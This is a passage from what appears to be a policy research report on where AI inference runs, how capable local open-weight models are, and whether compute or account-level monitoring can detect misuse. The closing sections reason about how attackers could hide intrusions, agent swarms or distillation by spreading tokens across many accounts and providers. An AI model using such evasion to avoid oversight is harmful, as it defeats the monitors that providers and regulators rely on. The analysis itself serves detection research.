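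### Who runs the machines abroad

A government may have chips on its territory and still have little control over them. In their follow-up paper, copied on a Chinese site as *人工智能计算主权*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu divide compute sovereignty into three levels: the amount of AI compute in a country, the nationality of the data centres' owners, and the nationality of the chip suppliers. According to ITPro, only the United States, China and a handful of European countries in the census had sites run by domestic cloud companies. The list would probably be longer if the census included smaller local providers.

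In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2026), Richardson, Yi and colleagues measured foreign control across 775 existing or planned data-centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects, but these made up 48 per cent of the total investment value, which the researchers used as a stand-in for computing capacity. Projects operated by Chinese companies made up 5 per cent of the total value. Among projects described as having AI uses, the American share by value was 56 per cent.

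These figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the world's computing the United States could reach through either its territory or its companies. If 54 per cent is on American soil and American companies run 48 per cent of the rest, the total is

54 + 0.48 × 46 ≈ 76 per cent.

The true figure could be quite different. Richardson and colleagues say Chinese projects are underreported. If they missed projects in China worth half as much as everything they found, the figure would fall to 69 per cent. But 36 per cent of the value they found had no identified operator. If American companies run the same share of those projects as of the rest, the figure would rise to 88 per cent. The data also end in 2024 and cover data centres in general, so they don't measure inference directly.

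National computing programmes have so far barely changed these proportions. Lehdonvirta and colleagues describe Europe's LUMI supercomputer in Finland, which has 11,912 AMD chips, as a possible alternative to the large clouds. Even on the generous assumption that each chip matches an H100, LUMI would have less than 1 per cent of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025.

Many larger projects rely on the same foreign companies. Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt site, involves Oracle and SoftBank as well as the Emirati firm G42. Nvidia and Deutsche Telekom are building a "sovereign" cloud in Europe, which would give a European company control of the machines but not the chip supply. Stanford HAI found that products from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, AWS and OpenAI can increase a country's control over its infrastructure and data, but often rearrange its dependence on foreign suppliers.

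### What one operator's home government can do

A government that can give orders to an operator doesn't need to find each of its sites. On 12 June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both for everyone that day instead of trying to sort users by nationality, according to The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*. The order affected customers in every country, wherever the machines were, for two weeks before the government began to relax it.

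The order also treated access to a model over the internet as an export. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that companies might have to control every internal tool or agent that passes prompts to a restricted model, including tools used by foreign employees. A customer can get around rules on where chips may go by sending requests to chips in another country. Access rules cover that case, provided the company running the model obeys them.

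The countries that host the machines have less power over the service than the operator's home government. Suppose an American operator runs a model at ten sites of equal capacity, each in a different country. The US government could order changes at all ten. Any one host could shut down a tenth of the capacity, but the operator could send the traffic to the other nine sites, and the host's own citizens might still be able to use the model. Host governments could do more by acting together or by threatening to close their markets to the operator.

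Dispersal also makes it harder for host governments to recognise misuse. If an agent sends 200 requests and worldwide routing spreads them evenly across five countries, each host has access to at most 40. The operator could still link all 200 through the customer's account if residency rules allow it to combine the records, which may be in several countries. When Amazon moves a request between regions, it normally keeps stored data where the request began, but AWS's *Geographic cross-Region inference* explains that any copy it keeps for detecting abuse stays in the region that processed the request.

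The operator may also receive conflicting orders. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, lets American investigators demand data that American companies hold abroad, and China's National Intelligence Law may have a similar reach. The host country can object under its own privacy law. Richardson and colleagues point out that a legal claim gives a government control only if the government can enforce the claim, the company cooperates and existing agreements permit it.

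The countries most worried about such claims have a reason to replace American operators with domestic ones. Their own governments could then supervise inference more easily, and the US government would have less power over it. For instance, a European company running an open-weight model on its own machines could ignore an order like the one Anthropic received in June, unless it depended on American suppliers in some other way.

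## Estimating how much capable inference runs outside the large clouds

When a company runs an open-weight model on its own machines, no provider counts the tokens, so nobody publishes how much of this inference happens. Outsiders can still work out what hardware this inference needs, how good the available models are and roughly how many suitable machines exist. We call a model "capable" if it is at most about a year behind the strongest closed models, which is close enough to do serious work or harm.

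People run their own copies of models on phones and personal computers, on servers their employer owns, on chips rented from smaller clouds such as CoreWeave, and on chips rented from a hyperscaler. In the last case the model runs inside a large cloud, but the hyperscaler supplies only the chips. The customer chooses the model and handles the prompts, although the hyperscaler can close the account.

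### What fits in memory

A chip can generate text quickly only if the model's parameters are in its memory. The space they need is

gigabytes = billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8.

Developers have usually stored each parameter in 16 or 8 bits, but people who run models themselves often compress them to 4. At 4 bits, 30 billion parameters take 15 gigabytes and a trillion take 500. Open Magazine's *Meta Just Put a 30B AI Model on Your Laptop* reports that Meta's Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion parameters, runs on consumer graphics chips. At 4 bits, it would fit on a good gaming card with 32 gigabytes of memory. Kimi K2.6, with a trillion parameters, would fit on a server with eight H100s, which have 640 gigabytes in total. A phone can spare only a few gigabytes, enough for a few billion parameters.

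The server's remaining 140 gigabytes of memory hold the cache for each user's request. Epoch AI's formulas for Kimi K2.6 imply that the cache for a request of 8,000 to 9,000 tokens takes up about 0.3 gigabytes, so the server could hold almost 500 of them. The average agentic request on OpenRouter is ten times as long, so the server could hold fewer than 50.

The largest open-weight models are now too large for this server. Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models in November 2026. Its 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1,400 gigabytes at 4 bits each. Local Model Watch's *MiniMax-M4* (2026) reports 2.74 trillion parameters for a model that MiniMax announced in December. Either model would still fit on one server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, which together hold about 2,300 gigabytes.

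Some users compress models further. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) describes a version of DeepSeek V4 Flash that stores most of its 284 billion parameters in about 2 bits each and the most sensitive ones in 8. It takes up 80.8 gigabytes and runs on a laptop with 128 gigabytes of memory. Compression to 4 bits typically lowers a model's score on Artificial Analysis' index by 1 to 3 points, and the mixed version loses slightly more. Published scores come from uncompressed models, so they slightly overstate the performance of the compressed models people run at home.

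Edge0 (2026), a developer of models for personal computers, reports running a 145-billion-parameter model on a laptop using at most 29 gigabytes of memory. That is 1.6 bits per parameter, so the software must either compress the model drastically or leave much of it on disk until needed. The company's claim that the model rivals frontier cloud models needs an independent test.

### Speed and cost

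For a single user, the limit on speed is usually how fast the computer can read the parameters:

tokens per second ≤ memory speed ÷ gigabytes read per token.

Apple's fastest 2026 laptop chip, the M5 Max, reads 614 gigabytes a second from memory. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B model takes up 15 gigabytes, so memory speed limits it to about 41 tokens a second. *The LLM Time Machine* reports 22 tokens a second in tests on a laptop with this chip, which is faster than most people read.

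Sparse models run faster because they read only some of their parameters for each token. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B takes 63 gigabytes but uses only 5.1 billion parameters for each token, and it reached 40 to 60 tokens a second on the previous generation of laptop. Mori Shige (2026), an engineer who tested several models on a small Nvidia desktop machine, found that sparse models at 4 bits had become the standard choice for local use by summer 2026. Generation on these laptops slows by 30 to 50 per cent once the text passes about 10,000 tokens, which is a serious handicap for agents.

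A server is more efficient because it handles requests in batches. Eight H100s can read about 27 terabytes a second from memory at their peak. With the losses Epoch AI found in its Kimi benchmarks, a server with eight H100s running Kimi K2.6 for 100 users at once would give each about 14 tokens a second.

| Setting | Example model | Rough speed | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | Qwen3.6 27B | 22 tokens a second for one user | A high-end laptop |
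| Company's own eight-chip server | Kimi K2.6 | 14 tokens a second for each of 100 users | $300,000–500,000 |
| Eight chips from a smaller cloud | Kimi K2.6 | The same | $16 an hour at $2 per chip |
| Eight chips from a hyperscaler | Kimi K2.6 | The same | Often more than $16 an hour |

Deloitte puts the price of the company's own server at $400,000. Spread over a four-year life, that is about $11 an hour before electricity and staff, so owning a server is a little cheaper than renting one if it is always busy.

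With 100 users, the rented server produces about 5 million output tokens an hour at roughly $3 per million, close to the $4 that Kimi's developer, Moonshot, charged for K2.6. With one user, it produces about half a million an hour at more than $30 per million. A company with light or irregular demand would therefore pay much less by sending its requests to a commercial host. It would run the model itself only if it cared a lot about privacy, control or independence. Somebody planning a crime might care enough about these to do so.

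### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI used its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, to measure how far open-weight models lag behind the strongest models. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date when the strongest model in the world was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months, compared with three in an earlier study covering 2023 to October 2025.

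Four months is probably too short an estimate of the lag. The test counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the older closed model in as few as 5 per cent of simulations that resample the benchmark scores. Requiring a higher score outright raises the lag to six months. The average gap was 8 points, or about seven months of progress, since Epoch AI has found that the frontier rises by about 14 points a year. Open models also tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively for public ones. In addition, the index can't include closed models that laboratories have not released.

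| What the study measured | When | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| General capability (Epoch AI) | January–May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| General capability (yaroslavvb) | June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Hacking and computer security (AISI) | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Hacking and computer security (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

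The September and October figures come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The July figure is for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, and comes from AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, which had previously found a gap of 6 to 10 months. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber abilities of any open model at its release, but found it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The two assessments are compatible because a model a few months behind can be much less capable. AISI had recorded some of its largest jumps in cyber ability in April, two months before GLM-5.2 came out.

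*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports the shortest lag in the table, which has the same problem. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on Artificial Analysis' index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model had already reached 60. The lag measures how long ago closed models reached the score open models have now, so it doesn't predict how long open models will take to reach 60.

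### From the frontier to a home computer

In its newest estimate for consumer hardware, from August 2025, Epoch AI found that one top gaming card, then costing under $2,500, could run models that matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model released in July 2025 scored 53 on the then-current version of Artificial Analysis' index, while OpenAI's o1 had scored 52 the previous December. Epoch AI warned that the lag in real use might be longer, since developers are more likely to optimise small models for particular benchmarks.

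Later results support the warning. By May 2026, the best model that fitted on a 128-gigabyte laptop scored 47 on a newer version of the index. According to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), the best open model of any size scored 54 at about that time, and the best closed model scored 60. Alibaba then released Qwen3.8 27B, and Tunguz reported that it scored 52, one point above GLM-5.2, a model 28 times as large.

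Artificial Analysis has since moved to a harder index with many long agent tasks, on which Qwen3.8 27B scores 20, GLM-5.3 (the successor to GLM-5.2) scores 32 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 46. Part of the gap between Qwen and GLM comes from Z.ai's improvements, but the two probably looked equal before mostly because of the older tests.

A small difference in scores can also matter more than it seems. In *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool*, Ellis compares two models on a software repair benchmark. Qwen3.6 27B solved 77.2 per cent of the problems and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 88.6 per cent, so the local model failed twice as often. If a job needed ten such repairs in a row, and each succeeded independently, Qwen would finish it 8 per cent of the time and Opus 30 per cent. Georgi Gerganov, who created widely used software for running models locally, called Qwen3.6 27B very capable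 in a comment quoted by Willison (2026) and said he used it almost daily, but for small, mundane tasks.

Six to twelve months still seems a fair estimate for answering hard exam questions on a home computer. For long agent jobs, a year is probably closer to the minimum.

### How much inference this adds up to

The evidence on volume is much poorer. Deloitte forecast that companies would spend more than $50 billion in 2026 on AI servers for their own premises, while spending on AI data centres would reach $400 to $450 billion. Companies' own servers would then account for about a tenth of the total. The forecast dates from 2025, and spending doesn't show how much capable inference the servers run. Their owners might use them to train models or inspect products on an assembly line, or leave them idle at night.

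Chip ownership gives another rough estimate. Five American hyperscalers owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If the same share applies to the 16 million H100-equivalents in operation, other owners had about 4.6 million running. SpaceXAI used about 0.6 million of those. Chinese companies had many of the rest, as did clouds that rent most of their chips to frontier developers or hyperscalers. Suppose that leaves 2 to 3 million, of which 50 to 80 per cent does inference, and that between a quarter and three-fifths of that inference runs capable language models. Then

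low case: 2 million × 50% × 25% = 0.25 million

high case: 3 million × 80% × 60% = 1.44 million.

Frontier developers and their cloud partners used 2 to 4 million chips to serve their models. If they used 3 million, the midpoint, the low and high cases would be 8 and 32 per cent of the combined total. The last percentage in each line is a pure guess, and so is the number of chips left over. The range includes commercial hosts that serve open-weight models from smaller clouds, so the amount that companies run for themselves must be smaller. It excludes China and the copies that customers run on hyperscalers' chips.

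Personal computers add little. In the server example, each H100 produces about 176 tokens a second across all users, the same as eight of the laptops running Qwen combined. If ten million people each generated text on such a laptop for an hour a day, about 417,000 laptops would be running at any moment. Using a much weaker model, they would match the output of 52,000 H100s, or less than 2 per cent of the 3 million. Deloitte expected phones and PCs to do very little of the world's AI computing in 2026, because their AI chips can handle only simple requests such as summarising an email.

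Most other figures cited for open-weight use don't measure how much of it happens outside the large clouds. Gillin (2026), in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*, reports that open models' share of tokens on Vercel's AI gateway rose from 7 per cent in December 2025 to 56 per cent in August 2026. Vercel's gateway works like OpenRouter, and a hospital running a model on its own servers has no reason to use either. The rise is good evidence that software developers are choosing open models, but it doesn't show where those models run.

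Most companies that want an open-weight model get it through Hugging Face, but download counts are a poor measure of how much a model is used. An automated test that fetches a tiny model a thousand times adds a thousand downloads, even though it runs far less inference than a bank that downloads Kimi once and serves it to 50,000 employees.

In a mid-2025 Menlo Ventures survey, Meta and DeepSeek together accounted for 10 per cent of businesses' model use, presumably nearly all of it of open-weight models. But the survey didn't separate models that companies ran themselves from those they bought as a service. A better survey would collect the number of tokens each company processes on machines it controls, though many companies might not know that number.

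### American companies and Chinese models

The four highest-ranked open-weight models in Artificial Analysis' November comparison came from Chinese developers. The best American one, from Thinking Machines, scored 31, compared with 46 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. So an American company that wants the strongest model it can run itself will probably choose a Chinese one.

Many US companies already use Chinese open-weight models, according to a November 2026 report by the Republican chairs of two US House committees. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) lists Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the report's examples. Companies like these models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and good enough. Dheeraj Pandey, who runs the software company DevRev, told Gillin that open-weight models are almost as accurate as frontier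 ones on business tasks in the company's own benchmark. DevRev sells AI agents, so it benefits from cheap models, but the claim is plausible for routine customer service.

The House report calls the trend a security risk and warns that removing the models later would take years. It recommends barring them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Such a ban could change what contractors use, but it couldn't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. Adoption by itself also doesn't mean that inference has left the large clouds, because a company can use a Chinese model through an American host or on chips rented from Amazon.

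### Does heavier inference make open weights matter less?

Ord argues that if models improve mainly by reasoning for longer on each task, someone who downloads one avoids the cost of training but must still pay for the extra reasoning. An open-weight model that needs a hundred times as much inference is less useful to its users than an equally capable model that needs little, and less dangerous to others if misused. Similarly, a thief who stole a model's weights and wanted to run it on the scale of a leading AI service would spend far more on inference than the theft had saved on training.

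Others argue that efficient open-weight models let people avoid the clouds altogether. Ansari cites Alexander's argument that highly capable open models have made compute chokepoints partly obsolete, because use no longer has to pass through a few cloud providers. Ansari also cites Gomes, who argues that restricting open models without also overseeing hardware just moves the risk elsewhere.

The best open models have become more expensive to run, as Ord expected, though for a different reason. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, cost $0.94 per task on its index, nearly as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at $1.04. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens for K3, up from $4 for K2.6. K3 used 21 per cent fewer output tokens than K2.6, so the extra cost came from the model's size and Moonshot's pricing rather than longer reasoning. DeepSeek V4 Pro,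 an older and weaker model, cost only $0.04 per task.

At $0.94 each, a million tasks cost $940,000 and a hundred cost $94. Ord's argument is therefore strong when someone needs to run a model on a large scale, such as a state running a huge influence campaign or a company competing with OpenAI, but weak when someone needs only a few good answers. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 each, which many criminals could afford. The amount of inference needed for other kinds of serious misuse has to be estimated case by case.

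The cost of any given level of ability also keeps falling. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) reports second-hand that Epoch AI's Jean-Stanislas Denain accepted Ord's basic framework but said Ord underestimates this fall, which Denain put at 5- to 10-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates from about 3-fold a year on one mathematics test to as much as 1,000-fold for some levels of performance. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) puts the fall at about 13-fold.

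Suppose a dangerous task needs 1,000 chips today. The time until one eight-chip server can do it is

years = log(1,000 ÷ 8) ÷ log(yearly fall in cost).

That gives a wait of about two years if costs fall tenfold a year, three if they fall fivefold and four if they fall threefold. The real wait could be longer, because prices also fall when providers accept lower profits, which doesn't reduce the number of chips a task needs. Even so, the need for heavy inference seems to delay the spread of a dangerous ability by a few years rather than prevent it.

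Whether a delay is enough depends on the harm. If defenders can use the extra years to fix their software with better models, an attacker with an old model may achieve little. Help with making a biological weapon is different, because the ability needed stays much the same as models improve. For that kind of harm, the case against relying on clouds looks stronger than Ord's.

The 2026 shortage of memory chips supports Ord's argument. Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026) reports that the market researcher IDC forecasts a rise of about 29 per cent in the average smartphone price in 2026 and a fall of about 14 per cent in PC shipments. Supply agreements and AI orders already take about half of the world's memory capacity, so cloud companies with long contracts can get memory more easily than a small firm buying one server. The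 shortage matters most for models like Kimi K3.1 Pro, which need more than a terabyte of memory.

The memory needed to run a capable model has fallen faster than memory prices have risen. In October 2025, the best model for a 128-gigabyte laptop was gpt-oss-120B, which needed 63 gigabytes and scored 33 on Artificial Analysis' index at the time. Six months later, Qwen3.6 27B scored 46 and needed 15 gigabytes. Memory prices would have had to rise more than fourfold in those six months to make the memory for a model at least as capable as gpt-oss-120B more expensive. People who already own a suitable computer can also switch to a better model without buying more memory.

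## Estimating how much inference a serious misuse needs

One person asking a model for dangerous advice might use a few minutes of a chip's time, while a government using one to read a whole population's messages could keep thousands of chips busy every day. Overseers who had only records of computing volume might detect the surveillance but would almost certainly miss the request for advice.

The estimates below assume a model with 100 billion active parameters, running on H100s at 10 per cent of their peak 16-bit throughput. Each token takes 2 × 10^11 FLOP, so an H100 can process about 500 tokens a second, or 1.8 million an hour.

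### A single intrusion

The best public figures come from AISI's tests of whether models can break into simulated company networks. The attack on one network, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts with a limit of 100 million tokens each. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed it with a limit under 30 million tokens.

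An attempt that used the full budget would take

100 million tokens ÷ 1.8 million tokens per H100-hour ≈ 56 H100-hours.

A server with eight H100s could do this in seven hours. The 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025 provided 384 million chip-hours a day, so the attempt would use about 0.000015 per cent of one day's capacity. In mid-2026, Google's models were processing 100 million tokens about every tenth of a second.

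The estimate of 56 H100-hours is probably too high, because it ignores caching. With as much caching as the coding agents discussed earlier, the arithmetic would take only about 12 H100-hours. Prices also suggest heavy caching. Renting 56 H100-hours at $2 each would cost $112, but in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a run of 100 million tokens cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI warns that the real computing costs of the open-weight models may differ from these prices, because it ran them through other hosts.

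The Last Ones was an easy target in some ways, since nobody was defending it and the models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI's newest test, Zero Energy, is harder. Its network has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, with its cyber safeguards switched off, solved it in all 12 runs. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the fastest cost about $50.

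These prices allow a check that doesn't depend on the model's size or the number of tokens. Unless OpenAI sells below cost, $168 pays for at most 84 H100-hours at $2 each. That is about 50% more than the first estimate, for a much harder target.

Advice needs far less inference. Fifty answers of 2,000 tokens each would take about three minutes on one H100. Spending more tokens might not improve the advice much. AISI found that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and that scores on HealthBench, a set of health questions, stopped rising within the usual budgets. A model advising on a physical process usually can't test its advice, so this kind of misuse will probably continue to need little inference.

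### Whole populations and a million agents

Misuse needs much more inference when the harm comes from targeting millions of people or running a great many agents at once. The table's volumes for persuasion and surveillance are illustrative guesses.

| Kind of misuse | Tokens | H100-hours | Share of one day's world capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice: 50 answers of 2,000 tokens | 100,000 | 0.06 | 0.00000001% |
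| One intrusion at AISI's limit | 100 million | 56 | 0.000015% |
| Persuasion: 2,000 tokens a day for each of 10 million people | 20 billion a day | 11,000 a day | 0.003% |
| Surveillance: reading 20,000 tokens a day from each of 50 million people | 1 trillion a day | 560,000 a day | 0.14% |
| A million agents, each producing 50 tokens a second | 4.3 trillion a day | 2.4 million a day | 0.6% |

Mass persuasion by text takes less computing than people often assume. Writing to ten million people for a day would take about 20 billion tokens and occupy about 460 H100s. Latent.Space (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that its team used more than 20 billion tokens to try out a new model. Voice and video would take far more computing.

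The surveillance estimate depends heavily on the choice of model. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 23,000 H100s running all day. If a model with 5 billion active parameters could sort the messages well enough, it would need about 1,200 H100s.

The million agents together produce 50 million tokens a second, so they need

50 million ÷ 500 = 100,000 H100s.

The 0.6 per cent covers only the text the agents write, so it is best treated as a minimum for agents that work without pause. If they also read as much as the agents on OpenRouter, with the same caching as before, each would take in about 990 new tokens a second, and the force would need 2.1 million H100s, or 13 per cent of the world's capacity. That is probably too high, because chips process input much more efficiently than they generate output.

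Together, 100,000 H100s have a peak of about 10^20 FLOP per second, which happens to be the threshold at which the revoked American executive order covered a whole data centre (Caputo, 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*). A rule with that threshold might just cover the million agents if they all ran at one site, but it would miss them if their operator spread them across ten. It would also miss the eight-chip server in the intrusion example, whose capacity is 12,500 times too small.

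### How the estimates shift

The table below shows how several changes affect the two main cases. For the agents, it gives the number of chips needed to do the same work in the same time.

| Change | One task of 100 million tokens | A million agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56 H100-hours | 100,000 H100s (0.6% of capacity) |
| Only 3 attempts in 10 succeed | 185 H100-hours | 333,000 H100s (2%) |
| Ten times as many tokens | 560 H100-hours | 1 million H100s (6%) |
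| Smaller model, but more tokens | 176 H100-hours | 316,000 H100s (2%) |
| Cost falls 13-fold | 4 H100-hours | 7,700 H100s (0.05%) |

The second row uses Mythos Preview's success rate on The Last Ones, which implies an average of 3.3 attempts per success. An attacker who wanted to be about 95 per cent sure of succeeding at least once would need enough compute for nine attempts, or 500 H100-hours. This assumes the attempts are independent, but a model that lacks a necessary skill may fail every time. The estimate for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy needs no adjustment for failure.

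An agent can need far more tokens for longer tasks. AISI's rule of thumb is thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's task and billions for a week's work. The weekly figure may be high for an efficient run. The Last Ones takes a person 20 hours and needed a budget of at least 30 million tokens, so a 40-hour week at the same rate would need only about 60 million. Even a billion tokens take only 560 H100-hours.

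Many cyber tasks need much less than that. AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, with only 2.5 million tokens per attempt, succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in its suite of narrower tests, which would take a person up to 12 hours. That many tokens takes less than an hour and a half on one H100.

A smaller model uses less compute per token but may need more tokens to reach the same result. On one test of reasoning over long texts, MIRI found that models trained with 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP needed about ten times as many tokens as models trained with ten times the compute. If a developer cuts training compute tenfold by reducing the model's size and its training data by the same factor, the model will be about 3.2 times smaller. The task would then take about three times as much inference compute (10 ÷ 3.2), as in the table.

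Sometimes extra tokens can't make up for a weaker model at all. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones, then stalled. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy.

Attackers haven't always needed the strongest models, though. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that the cases Anthropic published in September 2026 involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The stronger Fable and Mythos models appeared in only one case, an attempt to copy Claude's abilities. Tighter safeguards on those models or misuse that Anthropic didn't detect could explain the pattern.

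Falling costs make misuse harder to detect by its volume. The 13-fold fall in the table is Epoch AI's general estimate for a single year. Zero Energy gives costs for one task. GPT-6 Astra, released in early September, had a median cost of $429 per solution, 2.6 times that of GPT-6.2 Astra less than three months later.

The world's capacity is also growing. If it grew 2.6-fold in a year while the number of chips needed for a million agents fell 13-fold, the agents' share of capacity would drop from 0.6 to about 0.02 per cent.

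### Why a total cannot reveal one intrusion

Caputo suggests that regulators could monitor inputs to AI, including inference compute. Suppose a regulator received a daily total of the computing OpenAI used to serve its users. At the end of 2025 this was about half of 1.74 million H100-equivalents, or 21 million chip-hours a day. A 1 per cent change in demand from one day to the next would be about 209,000 chip-hours, as much as 3,800 intrusions would use at AISI's limit. Measuring the total more precisely wouldn't help the regulator detect an intrusion, because the variation comes from ordinary customers doing slightly more or less work.

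A million agents would be easier to notice. If they all ran on OpenAI's servers, they would take up more than a tenth of its serving capacity. But OpenAI would hardly need to add up its total usage to find them, because the 100,000 H100s they would need cost $4.8 million a day at $2 an hour each, and somebody would have to pay that bill or steal the access.

A world total would be less useful than OpenAI's own figure. The industry's capacity is growing 2.6-fold a year from 16 million H100-equivalents, so it adds another 100,000 H100-equivalents about every two and a half days. An operator who spread the agents across several providers and some privately owned machines could therefore hide them in ordinary growth.

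### What an account record adds, and its false alarms

Records for each account allow a much narrower comparison, between an account's current use and its usual use. An account that normally uses a million tokens a day stands out if it suddenly uses 100 million overnight. Ansari notes that monitoring individual queries raises more serious privacy problems than monitoring training runs. Counting tokens avoids some of those problems because nobody has to read the prompts.

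But a lot of harmless work uses a similar amount of inference. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost about $11 an hour. Latent.Space put the cost of using GPT-6 Astra as a software engineer at under $6 an hour. The same model finished the video game Portal in 24 hours for $571, or about $24 an hour, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*. That run would also have triggered a volume alarm set to detect the intrusion.

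Companies defending their networks could cause false alarms too. *BlueSTAR* (2026), a paper on automated cyber defence, calculates that giving a language model the complete log of events during an eight-minute attack would take about 112 million tokens, at 167 events a second and 1,400 tokens per event. That is more than AISI's limit for an entire attack. A company that did this all day would use 20 billion tokens. The paper's own system instead sends the model short summaries, which take about 5,000 tokens over the eight minutes. Defenders with efficient software would therefore cause far fewer false alarms.

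How many alarms are false depends on how rare serious misuse is. If p is the share of accounts involved in it, h the fraction of those that the alarm catches and f the fraction of harmless accounts that it flags by mistake, then

share of alarms that are correct = p × h ÷ (p × h + (1 − p) × f).

Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, 100 of them dangerous. An alarm that catches 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest produces about 100,000 false alarms, or 1,100 for each correct one. If better information about customers cut the false-alarm rate to 1 in 10,000, the alarm would flag about 1,090 accounts, 8 per cent of them dangerous, which a small team could investigate. Raising the volume limit to a billion tokens would also reduce false alarms, but the alarm would then miss the single intrusion.

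Nobody outside the companies knows the value of p. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026, but Anthropic bans accounts for many reasons, including use from countries it doesn't serve. In a separate study of cyber misuse, Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026, which is less than 0.01 per cent of the number banned in the first half of 2026. Basing p on all the bans would greatly exaggerate serious misuse, while basing it on the 832 would leave out the attackers Anthropic missed and every harm unrelated to hacking.

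According to the same study, how well people coordinate a model's work now separates high-risk from low-risk users better than technical skill does. This makes account records more promising for spotting misuse, since coordinated agents tend to send many automated requests in a regular pattern. But agents at well-run software companies do the same. Anthropic found the 832 accounts through its investigators' work and automated safeguards, including classifiers that use more information than request volume.

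### Whether persistence gives attackers away

Supporters of volume monitoring can reply that the single intrusion is an artificial case. Real attackers fail, try again and go after many targets, so they should use more inference in total.

In September 2025, a group probably linked to China used Claude against about 30 technology companies, financial firms, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, according to MITRE, a non-profit organisation that catalogues cyberattacks. If the group used a billion tokens on each target, ten times AISI's limit for one attempt, the total would be 30 billion tokens, or about 16,700 H100-hours. That would keep about 23 H100s busy for a month. The campaign would be too small to notice in any company's total inference, and if it ran on one account, that account would use somewhat more than the Latent.Space team.

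Even many attackers together would use a small share of inference compute. If each of the 832 banned accounts had used a billion tokens over the year, together they would have occupied 53 H100s on average. To take up 1 per cent of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025, attackers would have had to run about 7,500 tasks a day, each using 100 million tokens. At Zero Energy's median price per task, that would have cost nearly $1.3 million a day.

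Disclosed cases of misuse aren't a representative sample. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. Anthropic called these its most notable and novel cases rather than typical ones, according to the American radio station WDBO. The average attacker may use less inference than these groups did, and a larger campaign could have escaped detection.

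The reply is stronger for account records, since 30 billion tokens on one account would be hard to overlook, but attackers can use many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes a network that resold access to Claude through more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, mixing attempts to copy the model's abilities with unrelated customers' requests. If such a network spread 30 billion tokens evenly, each account would use 1.5 million, about as many as 17 average agentic requests on OpenRouter. For a single intrusion, each account would use 5,000 tokens, little more than one ordinary question uses. Anthropic must have linked the accounts somehow, because it counted them, but the token totals of individual accounts would hardly have been enough to link them.

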